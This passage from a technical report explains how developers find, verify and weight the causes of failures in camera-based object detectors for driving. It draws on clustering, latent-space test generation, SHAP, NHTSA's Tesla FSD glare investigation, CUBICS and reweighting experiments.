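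Another of Fahmy's methods, for failures in real-world images, describes a cluster as a rule about the settings of the simulator that produced the network's training images. A hypothetical rule is "head turned by more than 40 degrees and light from the left". The method covered 26 clusters from three networks. Such a rule is easier to test than a label like "odd lighting", because the simulator can produce new images that fit it. Fahmy compared each network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy over all settings.

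To find out whether clusters match real causes, Fahmy also planted failures with known causes and tried many combinations of algorithms. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have the same planted cause, so a cluster with 18 images of covered mouths and two of turned heads has a purity of 90%. Coverage is the share of planted causes that the clusters capture. Some combinations averaged more than 90% purity, and some averaged more than 90% coverage. The combination Fahmy treats as best for rare causes uses features from VGG16, an older general-purpose image network, instead of the tested network's responses, so a tester can apply it to a system whose internals the manufacturer keeps secret.

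A cluster from driving data can also come from a single event. Thirty consecutive frames of one missed cyclist will form a very pure cluster, so the developer should count the separate drives in a cluster before attributing it to a cause.

### Searching a learned image space

Clustering can only group failures that the test set contains. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) creates new images instead. It uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into 16 numbers and a second network redraws the image from them. The numbers capture properties such as brightness, blur and size. Each possible set of 16 numbers is a point in the learned space, and neighbouring points give similar images. The type of traffic sign is a separate input, so the search can darken a stop sign without turning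 it into a different sign.

1. Train the autoencoder on 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.
2. Choose a class and a random point near the centre of the space.
3. Draw the image, run the classifier on it, and calculate which way to move each of the 16 numbers to increase the classifier's error. Move them all by a small step and repeat 20 times.
4. Keep the images for which the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and cluster their points. A dense cluster marks a failure region in the learned space.

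If $\delta$ is the distance moved from the starting point and $L$ the classifier's error, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + 0.05\,\text{sgn}(\nabla L),\,-0.5,\,0.5\big)$$

The clipping keeps each number within 0.5 of its starting value, so that the image stays fairly ordinary.

Speth and colleagues used a search to generate 2,000 images for each class, 86,000 in total, in about seven minutes. The classifier got 76% of them wrong, compared with about 8% of images from random points. A better classifier, with 98.9% accuracy on real photographs, failed on 44% of searched images and 1.7% of random ones. The first classifier failed on 1,997 of the 2,000 "bicycles crossing" images, but on only 16% of the stop signs and 3% of the "no entry" signs, which have distinctive shapes or colours.

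The 76% depends on how far the search may go (it was 49% with a limit of 0.25 and 91% with a limit of 1), so it is not a robustness figure. The classifier also tended to fail more often on signs with few training photographs, which suggests that it needs more examples of them. But the autoencoder learned from the same photographs, so these failures may instead occur because it draws the rare signs badly. A person would have to check whether the failed images still show a recognisable sign.

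Speth and colleagues also planted a fault in a classifier and report that it appeared as an identifiable failure region. However, the method failed on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, because the autoencoder produced only blurred images. Street scenes are more complex than these photographs. Newer image generators can produce sharper scenes, but they typically represent an image with far more than 16 numbers, which makes clustering harder.

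### Relating failures to measured factors

With both methods, a person still has to name what the images in a cluster share. A developer can instead start with named factors and calculate how strongly each is related to failure. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) did this for SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, three detectors of the time.

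1. Record the factors for every object in the images, such as its position in the image and its rotation relative to the camera.
2. Record whether the detector found the object, with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.
3. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict from the factors alone whether the detector will find an object.
4. Use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to divide each prediction among the factors.

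SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a profit among partners. Suppose detectors miss 10% of all pedestrians, 30% of small ones, 40% of partly hidden ones, and 70% of those that are both. The 60 extra points for a small, partly hidden pedestrian have to be divided between the two factors. If one learns first that she is small, size adds 20 points. If one already knows that she is partly hidden, it adds 30. SHAP takes the average, 25 points. Occlusion adds 30 or 40 points and gets 35, and together the two shares make 60. With $n$ factors, the calculation averages over every order $\pi$ in which one could learn them:

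$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

Here $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of factors that come before factor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the factors in $S$ are known.

Ponn and colleagues used 102,000 images from nuScenes and set aside 36,000 of them, from 300 scenes, as the test set. They found that many factors, including an object's rotation and its position in the image, had much the same influence on all three detectors. A test with an object in a difficult pose is therefore probably worth running on any similar detector. They left out objects more than 50 metres away, so the results don't cover the distance at which a car at 60 mph has to start braking, which is more than 70 metres even on a dry road.

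Earlier studies found lower detection rates for pedestrians smaller than 90 pixels, for those facing sideways, and in overexposed or underexposed images. Effect sizes can vary a lot between studies. For example, bad weather reduced detection performance by about 3% in one study and 27% in another.

### Why a correlate is not yet a cause

A distant pedestrian is small in the image, often dim, and more likely to be partly hidden by a parked car. If a detector misses such pedestrians, all three factors will correlate with failure, even if only one of them matters. In this invented example with 400 pedestrians, only size matters:

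| Pedestrians | Number | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and bright | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Large and dim | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Small and bright | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Small and dim | 180 | 72 | 40% |

The detector misses 36.5% of dim pedestrians and 8.5% of bright ones, but among pedestrians of the same size, dimness has no effect. A developer who looked only at brightness would conclude that dimness makes a miss four times as likely, and might spend months collecting images of dim pedestrians.

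SHAP doesn't necessarily solve this problem. For a small, dim pedestrian, the chance of a miss is 17.5 points above the average of 22.5%. If SHAP estimates the effect of dimness from the dim pedestrians in the data, most of whom are small, it assigns 7 of these points to dimness and 10.5 to size. Some versions of SHAP vary each factor independently and would assign none to dimness if the random forest has learned all four rows correctly. But two of those rows have only 20 examples each, and eight misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

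No version of the analysis can attribute failures to a factor that nobody recorded. If the real cause is motion blur and the data contain only size and brightness, the analysis will attribute the failures to those two factors. A recorded factor can also be a proxy for another. For example, objects at the edge of an image are often cut off, so an apparent effect of position may partly be an effect of missing parts.

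### Changing one factor at a time

A tester can check a suspected cause by changing only that factor and seeing whether the failure disappears. Suppose a detector misses 72 small, dim pedestrians in a simulator. The tester renders each scene twice more, once with a brighter pedestrian and once with a larger one. If the detector still misses 70 of the brighter pedestrians but only four of the larger ones, then small size is a cause of most of these failures and dimness is not.

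The tester should also try to cause the failure by changing images the detector handled correctly. If the detector misses 70 of the 190 large pedestrians it had found when they are made smaller, but only two when they are dimmed at their original size, this also suggests that size is the cause. Testing in both directions matters most when a failure requires two factors together. If a detector fails only in fog at night, removing either the fog or the darkness prevents the failure, but adding just one of them to a clear daytime scene does not produce it. Both are causes, and testing in only one direction would not fully show their effects.

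Software that brightens a pedestrian in a real photograph may leave a visible edge around her, and the detector might respond to the edge instead of the brightness. As a control, the tester can cut out the pedestrian and paste her back unaltered. If this makes the detector miss her, the tester can't trust the results from other edits.

The IIHS clothing tests show that the same check works on a track. Only the clothes changed between the Mazda's runs at 20 lux, so the reflective strips caused its failure to slow. The tests did not show which weakness in the system the strips exposed.

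An engineer has to change the system instead of the scene to find that weakness. If the cause is too few training images of people in reflective strips, adding more should fix the failure. But any retraining changes the whole network, so the engineer needs a second network for comparison, retrained with the same number of ordinary images. If both networks then brake for people in strips, the added images of strips weren't what fixed the failure. If neither does, the engineer might next change the camera's exposure.

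### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads are much harder to explain because nobody can repeat them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software that relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation into FSD after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

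The investigation focuses on the part of the software that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare is the suspected triggering condition, but NHTSA defines the alleged defect as the system's failure to detect it and warn the driver.

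Tesla started work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This analysis is the closest thing to an intervention test that NHTSA has described. The update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes, and an earlier warning might not have prevented the three, since the driver would still have had to react in time.

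In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis covers the original and updated versions of the warning system, and six more recent incidents that may be related. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

Several of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from July, concern causes directly:

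- Would "direct photon counting", which Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, have improved detection in each crash?
- At what distance does the system detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare?
- How many images in the training and test data for the warning system show fog, glare or dust?
- Why did an update in 2024 change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime?

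The last question matters because a driver may fail to react even if the software recognises the glare. NHTSA also wants test records from before and after 2021, when Tesla began to remove radar from its cars, and everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Comparing cars from before and after 2021 would not isolate the effect of radar, because the software changed as well. A cleaner test would be to drive one car, with one software version, towards a stationary target in glare, with and without radar data.

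The letter also asks for the distance driven each month in each driving mode, but not for the distance driven in glare or fog, so those figures alone can't show how much either condition raises the crash rate.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one on the assessment of each crash. The public may learn little from the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

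The investigation was still open in mid-October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The article describes a new crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed motorway. It was nearly midnight, there were flares and emergency lights, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Darkness, the lights, the unusual road layout and the sleeping driver are all possible causes, and investigators had not confirmed that the software was active. The car's data logs could show whether it was, but they can't separate the effects of the other possible causes.

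### Whether studying failures unbalances the test data

Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* that studying individual malfunctions takes too long to cover a whole operating domain and can't show how robust a system is overall. They add that test data compiled from earlier accidents can become unbalanced.

Adding images that resemble known failures to a test set can make the overall pass rate misleading. Suppose a detector passes 950 of 1,000 representative images. The team adds 500 images that resemble known failures, and the detector passes 200 of them, so its pass rate on the enlarged set is 77%. After retraining, it passes 480 of the 500 and still passes 950 of the 1,000. Its pass rate on the enlarged set rises to 95%, although its pass rate on representative images hasn't changed. A manufacturer that published the 77% and 95% figures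 would appear to have made the system far more robust.

A collection of failures can also be unbalanced before anyone selects from it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A letter published by Senator Markey's office argues that the most serious crashes are especially likely to be missing, because an impact that destroys the car's communication system also stops the automatic report. If so, an analyst who clustered Tesla's crash reports would see too few of the worst crashes.

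Studying failures is still useful. An unbalanced test set can reveal a cause, but its pass rate should not be used to estimate performance on the road. Padusinski and colleagues themselves criticise benchmarks whose averages hide specific weaknesses, for example when a network scores well on people overall but badly on people who are stooping. Their list of seven typical weaknesses, which includes recognising people from the front but not from the side, comes largely from studies of individual failures.

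Their objection about time is weaker now, at least for small images, because Speth and colleagues can generate 86,000 tests in seven minutes. Computers can also cluster the failures, so an engineer may have to examine dozens of groups instead of thousands of images. Checking whether a suspected cause is real still takes much longer, especially if it requires a test track or a retrained network.

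## Using failure causes to correct a robustness figure

A developer who knows why a detector fails can correct the test result as well as the detector. If low sun causes most of the failures and is more common on the road than in the test, the raw failure rate is too low, and the developer can estimate by how much. The argument for such a correction goes like this:

1. Many failures share a cause.
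2. Analysis can identify these causes.
3. Weather records, traffic statistics or recorded drives show how often each cause occurs in operation.
4. Tests show how often the system fails when a cause is present.
5. A figure that weights each cause by its frequency in operation is therefore closer to the truth than the raw pass rate.

Each of the first four steps can go wrong, sometimes so badly that the raw figure was the better one.

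### A test with too little low sun

An invented test of 10,000 images has 50 failures, a rate of 0.5%. Low sun is present in 100 of the images, and 40 of the failures are among them. The detector therefore fails in 40% of low-sun images but in only 10 of the other 9,900, about 0.1%. If low sun makes up 5% of driving, and not 1% as in the test, the corrected failure rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times \frac{10}{9{,}900} \approx 2.1\%$$

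This is four times the raw rate. The calculation is the usual reweighting of a test set whose proportions are wrong, except that the categories come from an analysis of the failures.

The 40% is uncertain, because forty failures in 100 independent images are compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 50%. The corrected figure therefore lies between 1.6% and 2.6%, and even the lower end is three times the raw rate.

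The correction can also make a system look better. The second test below uses the same detector, but the tester deliberately collected images with low sun:

| Test | Low-sun images | Failures | Other images | Failures | Raw failure rate | Corrected rate | Range from chance error in low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy images | 100 | 40 | 9,900 | 10 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Many hard images | 2,000 | 800 | 8,000 | 8 | 8.1% | 2.1% | 2.0–2.2% |

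The harder test's raw figure is more misleading, but its corrected figure is more precise. A manufacturer would be tempted to correct the 8.1% and publish the 0.5% uncorrected. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to commit to the weights before the test.

### Whether failures share causes

There is good evidence that many failures do, including Fahmy's clusters of failed images and the Honda's repeated collisions with the dummy wearing reflective strips.

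The size of the correction depends on how many failures the cause accounts for. If only five of the 50 failures had occurred in low sun, the failure rate there would be 5%, still 11 times the rate elsewhere, but the corrected figure would be 0.7%, close to the raw 0.5%.

The correction is only partial. The 0.1% failure rate for all other driving, which reflects the ten failures without low sun, is still a raw test result. If the test also has too few wet nights, this rate will remain too low until someone finds that wet nights matter and gives them their own category.

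Categories must not overlap. If low sun and wet roads both cause failures, the tester needs separate failure rates for low sun alone, wet roads alone, both and neither. Adding one rate for low sun to another for wet roads would count failures on wet roads in low sun twice.

### When the named cause is wrong

Suppose the low sun is harmless on dry roads, and the detector fails only when the sun reflects off a wet surface. Half of the 100 low-sun images show wet roads, and all 40 failures are among those 50. On the road, however, only a tenth of low-sun driving is on wet surfaces, or 0.5% of all driving. The true failure rate is then

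$$0.005 \times 0.80 + 0.045 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.5\%$$

The raw figure happened to be right, and the correction to 2.1% made it four times too high. In a region where most low-sun driving is on wet roads, the same mistake would make the corrected figure too low.

Weighting works with any condition under which the failure rate is the same in the test and on the road, even if that condition doesn't cause the failures. "Low sun" would work if wet roads accompanied it equally often in both, but the test usually covers different places and seasons from those the fleet drives in. The actual cause of a failure is therefore a safer category than a condition that merely occurs with it.

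*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) presents a way to test, without new images, whether the attribute that defines a weak group causes its failures. The method compares members of the group with their most similar counterparts in another group, based on other recorded features. In the earlier example of 400 pedestrians, matching each dim pedestrian with a bright one of the same size reduces the gap in miss rates from 28 percentage points to zero, so brightness is not the cause. This comparison is possible only if the dataset records each pedestrian's size.

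Software that searches for conditions automatically can produce rules that make little physical sense. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) traces possible hazards of an automated parking system back to conditions such as fog and sun angle, then uses decision trees to learn the safe limits from simulation runs. For heavy rain at more than 57 km/h, one pair of learned rules puts visibility below about 2,600 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. This is most likely a quirk of the simulation runs. An engineer who used these rules as a failure cause would give extra weight to clear air.

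### How often the cause occurs

The frequency of low-sun driving affects the corrected figure even more than chance error in the failure rate does. Each additional percentage point of low-sun driving adds about 0.4 percentage points to the figure. If the true share is between 2% and 8%, the figure is between 0.9% and 3.3%.

Low sun is one of the easier causes to count. A car's clock, position and heading are enough to calculate where the sun is relative to the camera, and weather records show whether clouds hid it. Mud on the windscreen is much harder to count, because no public statistics exist for it and a dirty camera may not detect the dirt.

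The frequency also has to describe the same condition as the failure rate. A tester might read from an almanac that the sun is below 10 degrees for 5% of driving time. If the car faces the sun in only two fifths of that time, the relevant share is 2%, and the corrected rate is 0.9%, not 2.1%. The frequency must also use the same unit as the failure rate. A failure rate per stationary car requires the share of stationary cars that drivers meet in low sun. In winter, that share could well exceed low sun's share of driving time, because the sun is low during rush hour, when queues are common.

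Testers often know the separate shares of several conditions but not their combinations. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, propose a method for choosing the weights in such cases. Among all weights that reproduce the known shares, it picks the ones closest to equal. The weight of image $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,\xi\cdot\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,\xi\cdot\phi(x_j)}}$$

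where $\phi(x_i)$ lists the image's conditions as numbers, for example 1 for low sun and 0 otherwise, and the method adjusts $\xi$ until the weighted shares match those in operation. With low sun as the only condition, each low-sun image counts 5.2 times as much as any other, and the corrected rate is again 2.1%. Keeping the weights nearly equal limits the chance error, since no small group of images dominates the result more than it has to.

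Amoukou and colleagues report error estimates 30–70% better than earlier methods. They worked with tables of named features and explicitly excluded images, but a list of conditions for each image is such a table. Like any weighting method, theirs can't make up for conditions missing from the test. If the test contains low sun only on dry roads, weighting can't add low sun on wet roads. They also point out that no reweighting method can give an accurate estimate if the test and the target are incompatible.

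### Measuring the failure rate under a cause

A cause's failure rate tends to be overestimated when it is measured on the same images that were used to find the cause. Suppose a developer tests a detector under 50 conditions, with 20 images for each, and its true failure rate is 10% under all of them. There is an 89% probability that at least one condition will have five or more failures by chance, and the developer would then report a "cause" with a failure rate of at least 25%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the low-sun result, because there were 40 failures in 100 images and the rate elsewhere is 0.1%. But the 40% may still be somewhat too high, which the developer could check with a second set of low-sun images.

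The second set should come from new drives. If the original 100 images come from five drives of 20 frames each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.2, the images give only as much information as about 21 independent ones. The range for the corrected figure then widens from 1.6–2.6% to 1.2–3.1%.

A named cause can also be too broad. "Low sun" includes a sun 1 degree above the horizon directly behind the car and a sun at 10 degrees off to one side. Finer categories solve this problem but need more images. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the whole space of possible inputs. It divides the space into small cells, estimates a classifier's robustness in each, and weights the cells by how often they occur in use. The result is a probability of misclassification per input,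 with a confidence level. The paper demonstrates the method on simplified case studies. Street scenes vary far too much for a tester to fill every cell, so in practice named causes have to replace most cells.

### Untested and unknown causes

Now suppose the engineers know of a cause that the test didn't include, such as dust, and that it is present in 1% of driving. They have no failure rate for it, but the rate must lie between 0 and 100%. With $x$ as the unknown rate, the overall figure is

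$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.94 \times 0.001 + 0.01\,x$$

This gives a range from 2.1% to 3.1%. Including the chance error in the low-sun result widens it to between about 1.6% and 3.6%, which may be too wide to be useful. A manufacturer that needs to show a failure rate below 3% has to test the detector in dust, restrict the system to conditions without dust, or argue from other evidence that $x$ is well below 100%. If the detector passed 30 independent tests in dust, $x$ would probably be below 10%, and dust would add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate.

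For a cause that nobody has thought of, even the 1% is missing, but a random sample of ordinary driving can limit the cause's possible effect. If engineers look at 1,000 independent moments of driving and their list covers the conditions in all of them, unlisted conditions probably make up less than 0.3% of driving and so can add at most 0.3 points. This works only for conditions that a person would recognise as new, such as a vehicle type that didn't exist when the team wrote the list. If a detector misses grey cars in one narrow range of fog, the engineers would just tick "fog" for those images. To include such cases, they would have to count the detector's actual failures in the random sample.

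### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Ranges like these are awkward to combine when a safety argument rests on dozens of claims. Some researchers use subjective logic instead, which describes the support for a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the share of evidence for the claim, disbelief the share against it, and uncertainty is what remains because the evidence is limited. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they are

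$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is a conventional starting value that makes uncertainty 1 before any test and lets it shrink with each result. A fourth number, the base rate, is usually 0.5 and determines how to divide the uncertainty when someone needs a single probability.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) apply this to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall (the share of real objects found) of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

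The uncertainty is small because it depends only on the number of cones. It would still be 0.0008 if all 2,440 stood on the same dry road at noon, or if half of them were frames of a single cone. The invented low-sun test has an uncertainty of 0.0002, although its raw failure rate is too low by a factor of four.

Herd and Heinemann therefore add further uncertainty by hand to allow for limited knowledge of the data's quality. The amount has to be chosen, and this choice can affect the estimate more than the test results do. An engineer who trusts the data "80%" might keep 80% of the belief and disbelief and turn the rest into uncertainty, which gives 0.765, 0.035 and 0.201. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall drops from 95.6% to 86.5%. With a base rate of 0.9, it is 94.5%. The 2,440 results do not show which figure is right. Where the doubt has a known source, such as too little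 data with low sun, measuring that source is better than expressing it as a general lack of trust.

The method also updates confidence while the system runs. In simulation, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence rises slowly over stretches without violations and drops at once when one occurs. Such a monitor could give the first sign of a failure cause that nobody had listed. However, Herd and Heinemann deliberately make the drop larger than probability theory implies, so the resulting number can't be read as a failure rate. Detecting violations this way also requires the true position of every cone, which is available in the simulator but not to a car on the road.

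### Situation-aware estimation with CUBICS

In August 2026, the same research institute, Fraunhofer IKS, published a method that keeps separate evidence for each kind of driving condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, set it up as follows:

1. Divide the ODD into situations, such as "rain, night" or "clear, day".
2. Keep the belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each situation separately, and update them with every success or failure.
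3. Keep a second set of opinions about how often each situation occurs.
4. Combine the two into one overall figure with its own uncertainty.

If the situation is uncertain, the system splits the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. When rain has a probability of 80%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

The team first simulated a system with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had approached the true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. This shows that the arithmetic works when the situations are defined correctly.

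They then tested a large version of YOLOv12, a detector from 2025, on the 10,000 validation images of the driving dataset BDD100K. The results for people include these:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
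| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The best argument for the method is that the result in fog cannot be inferred from the overall recall of 65.3%. With only 22 people, the true recall in fog could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%, and the range would be wider if several of them stood in the same image. Herd and colleagues reasonably say this situation needs more testing before deployment, but if the 22 people are independent samples, the result already shows a weakness, since even 43% is far below the average.

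Recall was 65.32% both when the team pooled all people and when it took a weighted average across situations. The two figures had to match because the weights came from the same images as the results. If each situation's weight is its share of the people in the test, such as 17% for clear days, the weighted average equals the pooled average. The experiment therefore can't show whether weighting brings a figure closer to the truth. Testing that would require frequencies from another source. For a hypothetical fleet that meets half its pedestrians on clear days and half on rainy nights, recall would be about 62%.

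The uncertainty did change, and was 21 times as high for people and 15 to 25 times as high for bicycles, cars and trucks. As an ordinary 95% range, the pooled result is 64.7–65.9% and the combined one is roughly 62.6–68.1%. Herd and colleagues argue that the pooled range may be overconfident, but this is doubtful for the average over an unchanged mix of conditions. If each person in the test set is an independent random draw from those encountered in operation, the pooled range is correct, even though fog is harder than clear weather. The combined range is wider because of how subjective logic combines opinions about situations with little data. The extra width may be a sensible allowance for a changing mix, but it isn't a measured error.

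A stronger reason to distrust the narrow range is that CUBICS counts the 24,650 people as independent, although they appear in at most 10,000 images. People in the same image share its light and weather, and often its blur.

When evidence is scarce, the base rate affects the estimate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the estimate for foggy dawn and dusk from 21.7% to 28.3%, but leaves the one for clear days at 65.0%. The only truck on a foggy night went undetected, and from that single miss the method estimates a recall of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. That estimate comes almost entirely from the starting values, so an engineer should check the uncertainty before the recall.

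Wrong weather labels distort the estimates more. When the team moved increasing shares of the clear-day evidence into other situations, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. Based on the published counts, moving 1% of the clear-day evidence into the fog category would add about 42 people to the original 22 and raise the estimated recall from 25% to 51%. By the formula above, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would look more reliable even though it was less accurate. Herd and colleagues describe the uncertainty as increasing with such errors, which fits the clear-day category, because it loses evidence, but not the fog category, which gains it.

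Herd and colleagues name further limits. The number of situations multiplies with every added condition. A near, fully visible pedestrian counts the same as a distant, half-hidden one. The overall figure also omits any situation that nobody defined. The situations are defined by weather and lighting rather than by causes found by studying failures. If dark clothing at night causes failures, a "clear, night" category will hide its effect, just as the overall average hides the effect of fog.

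### Evidence that weighting improves an estimate

The obvious way to test the whole argument is to revise a raw robustness figure after analyzing the causes of failure, then compare both figures with the failure rate in use. Such studies are very scarce, and there may be none for camera perception in vehicles. The published work tests parts of the argument.

The closest experiment concerns faces. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, used networks that classify portraits as male or female. They arranged the data so that 1% of the images in the test set were blurry, compared with 30% in the target set that stood for use. One network, ResNet-50, was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. Its accuracy was therefore 97.4% in the test and 95.6% in use. The table shows how far different estimates were from the true accuracy in use, in percentage points:

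| Estimate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test result | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| Weighted by a general comparison of the images | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Weighted by "blurry" or "sharp" | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Weighting by the named condition removed about nine tenths of the error. This required correct answers for the test images, but only knowing which of the target images were blurry. A carmaker could do the same by labelling the weather in fleet recordings, without marking every pedestrian.

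But the experiment favoured the method. The researchers had created the difference between the two sets by changing the share of blurry images, so they knew which condition mattered and had a correct label for it. A developer who studies failures has to find the condition first.

The same work shows that an incomplete list of conditions can make the estimate inaccurate. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the target set consisted of examples in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. With this overlap as the only named condition, the estimate was off by 16.9 percentage points. Adding three more conditions reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding a general comparison of the texts, which requires no named conditions, reduced it to 0.6. In another text experiment, the general comparison alone was slightly more accurate than weighting by named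 conditions (errors of 0.03 and 0.12 points, respectively). Named causes are therefore useful but not always the best categories, and a tester can combine both approaches.

Chen and colleagues also split the possible error of a weighted estimate into three parts. One comes from relevant conditions that the user didn't name, another from wrong labels, and the rest from chance. Adding more images reduces only the error from chance.

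Researchers could test this more directly with existing driving data. They could split a large set of labelled drives into two parts, a random sample that represents real operation and a test set with too little rain and darkness. One team would study the failures in the test set, identify their causes and publish a corrected figure without seeing the random sample. A second team would then check whether the raw or the corrected figure was closer to the result on the random sample. Repeating this with several detectors and several kinds of imbalance would show how often cause analysis makes the figure more accurate and how often it makes it less accurate.

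### Retesting after a repair

Once the developer has repaired the fault, they have to measure the failure rate under that cause again, using images other than those that revealed it. Suppose the team adds the 100 low-sun images that revealed the fault to the training data and retrains the detector, which then passes 98 of them. Using the resulting 2% failure rate for low sun, the corrected overall figure falls from 2.1% to 0.2%. But on 100 low-sun images from new drives, the detector passes only 75, which gives an overall figure of 1.3%. Most of the difference is due to memorisation, as with any other overlap between training and test data.

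Retesting only the failed images is misleading even if nobody trains on them. Many failures are borderline, and any retraining will turn some of them into passes. Suppose a detector fails on 40 of the 100 low-sun images both before and after retraining, but ten of the old failures now pass and ten of the old passes now fail. On the 40 images that failed before, the pass rate has risen from 0% to 25%, although the detector hasn't improved. The retest therefore has to include the other 60 images.

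The same applies to every other condition, since retraining can affect any of them. If the repair raises the failure rate in ordinary conditions from 0.1% to 0.5%, the overall figure is 1.7% rather than 1.3%. For the same reason, results from the old version no longer describe the new one. CUBICS weights all past evidence equally, so unless the engineers restart the count after a repair, it would mix failures that no longer occur with passes that may no longer hold.

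Developers can reuse the images that revealed a fault to check that a later version hasn't brought it back, but they need other images to estimate performance. Hoss and colleagues note that the tests engineers use to remove weaknesses could also support the decision to release a system, provided they run them on separate data. The simplest way to do this is to divide the low-sun drives before anyone looks at the failures, then study one half and set the other aside. When data are scarce, this makes the estimate imprecise. With 50 images set aside, a measured failure rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. The half set aside can also be used for only one round, because using it to choose the best of several repaired versions would favour those that did well by chance and bias the estimate again.
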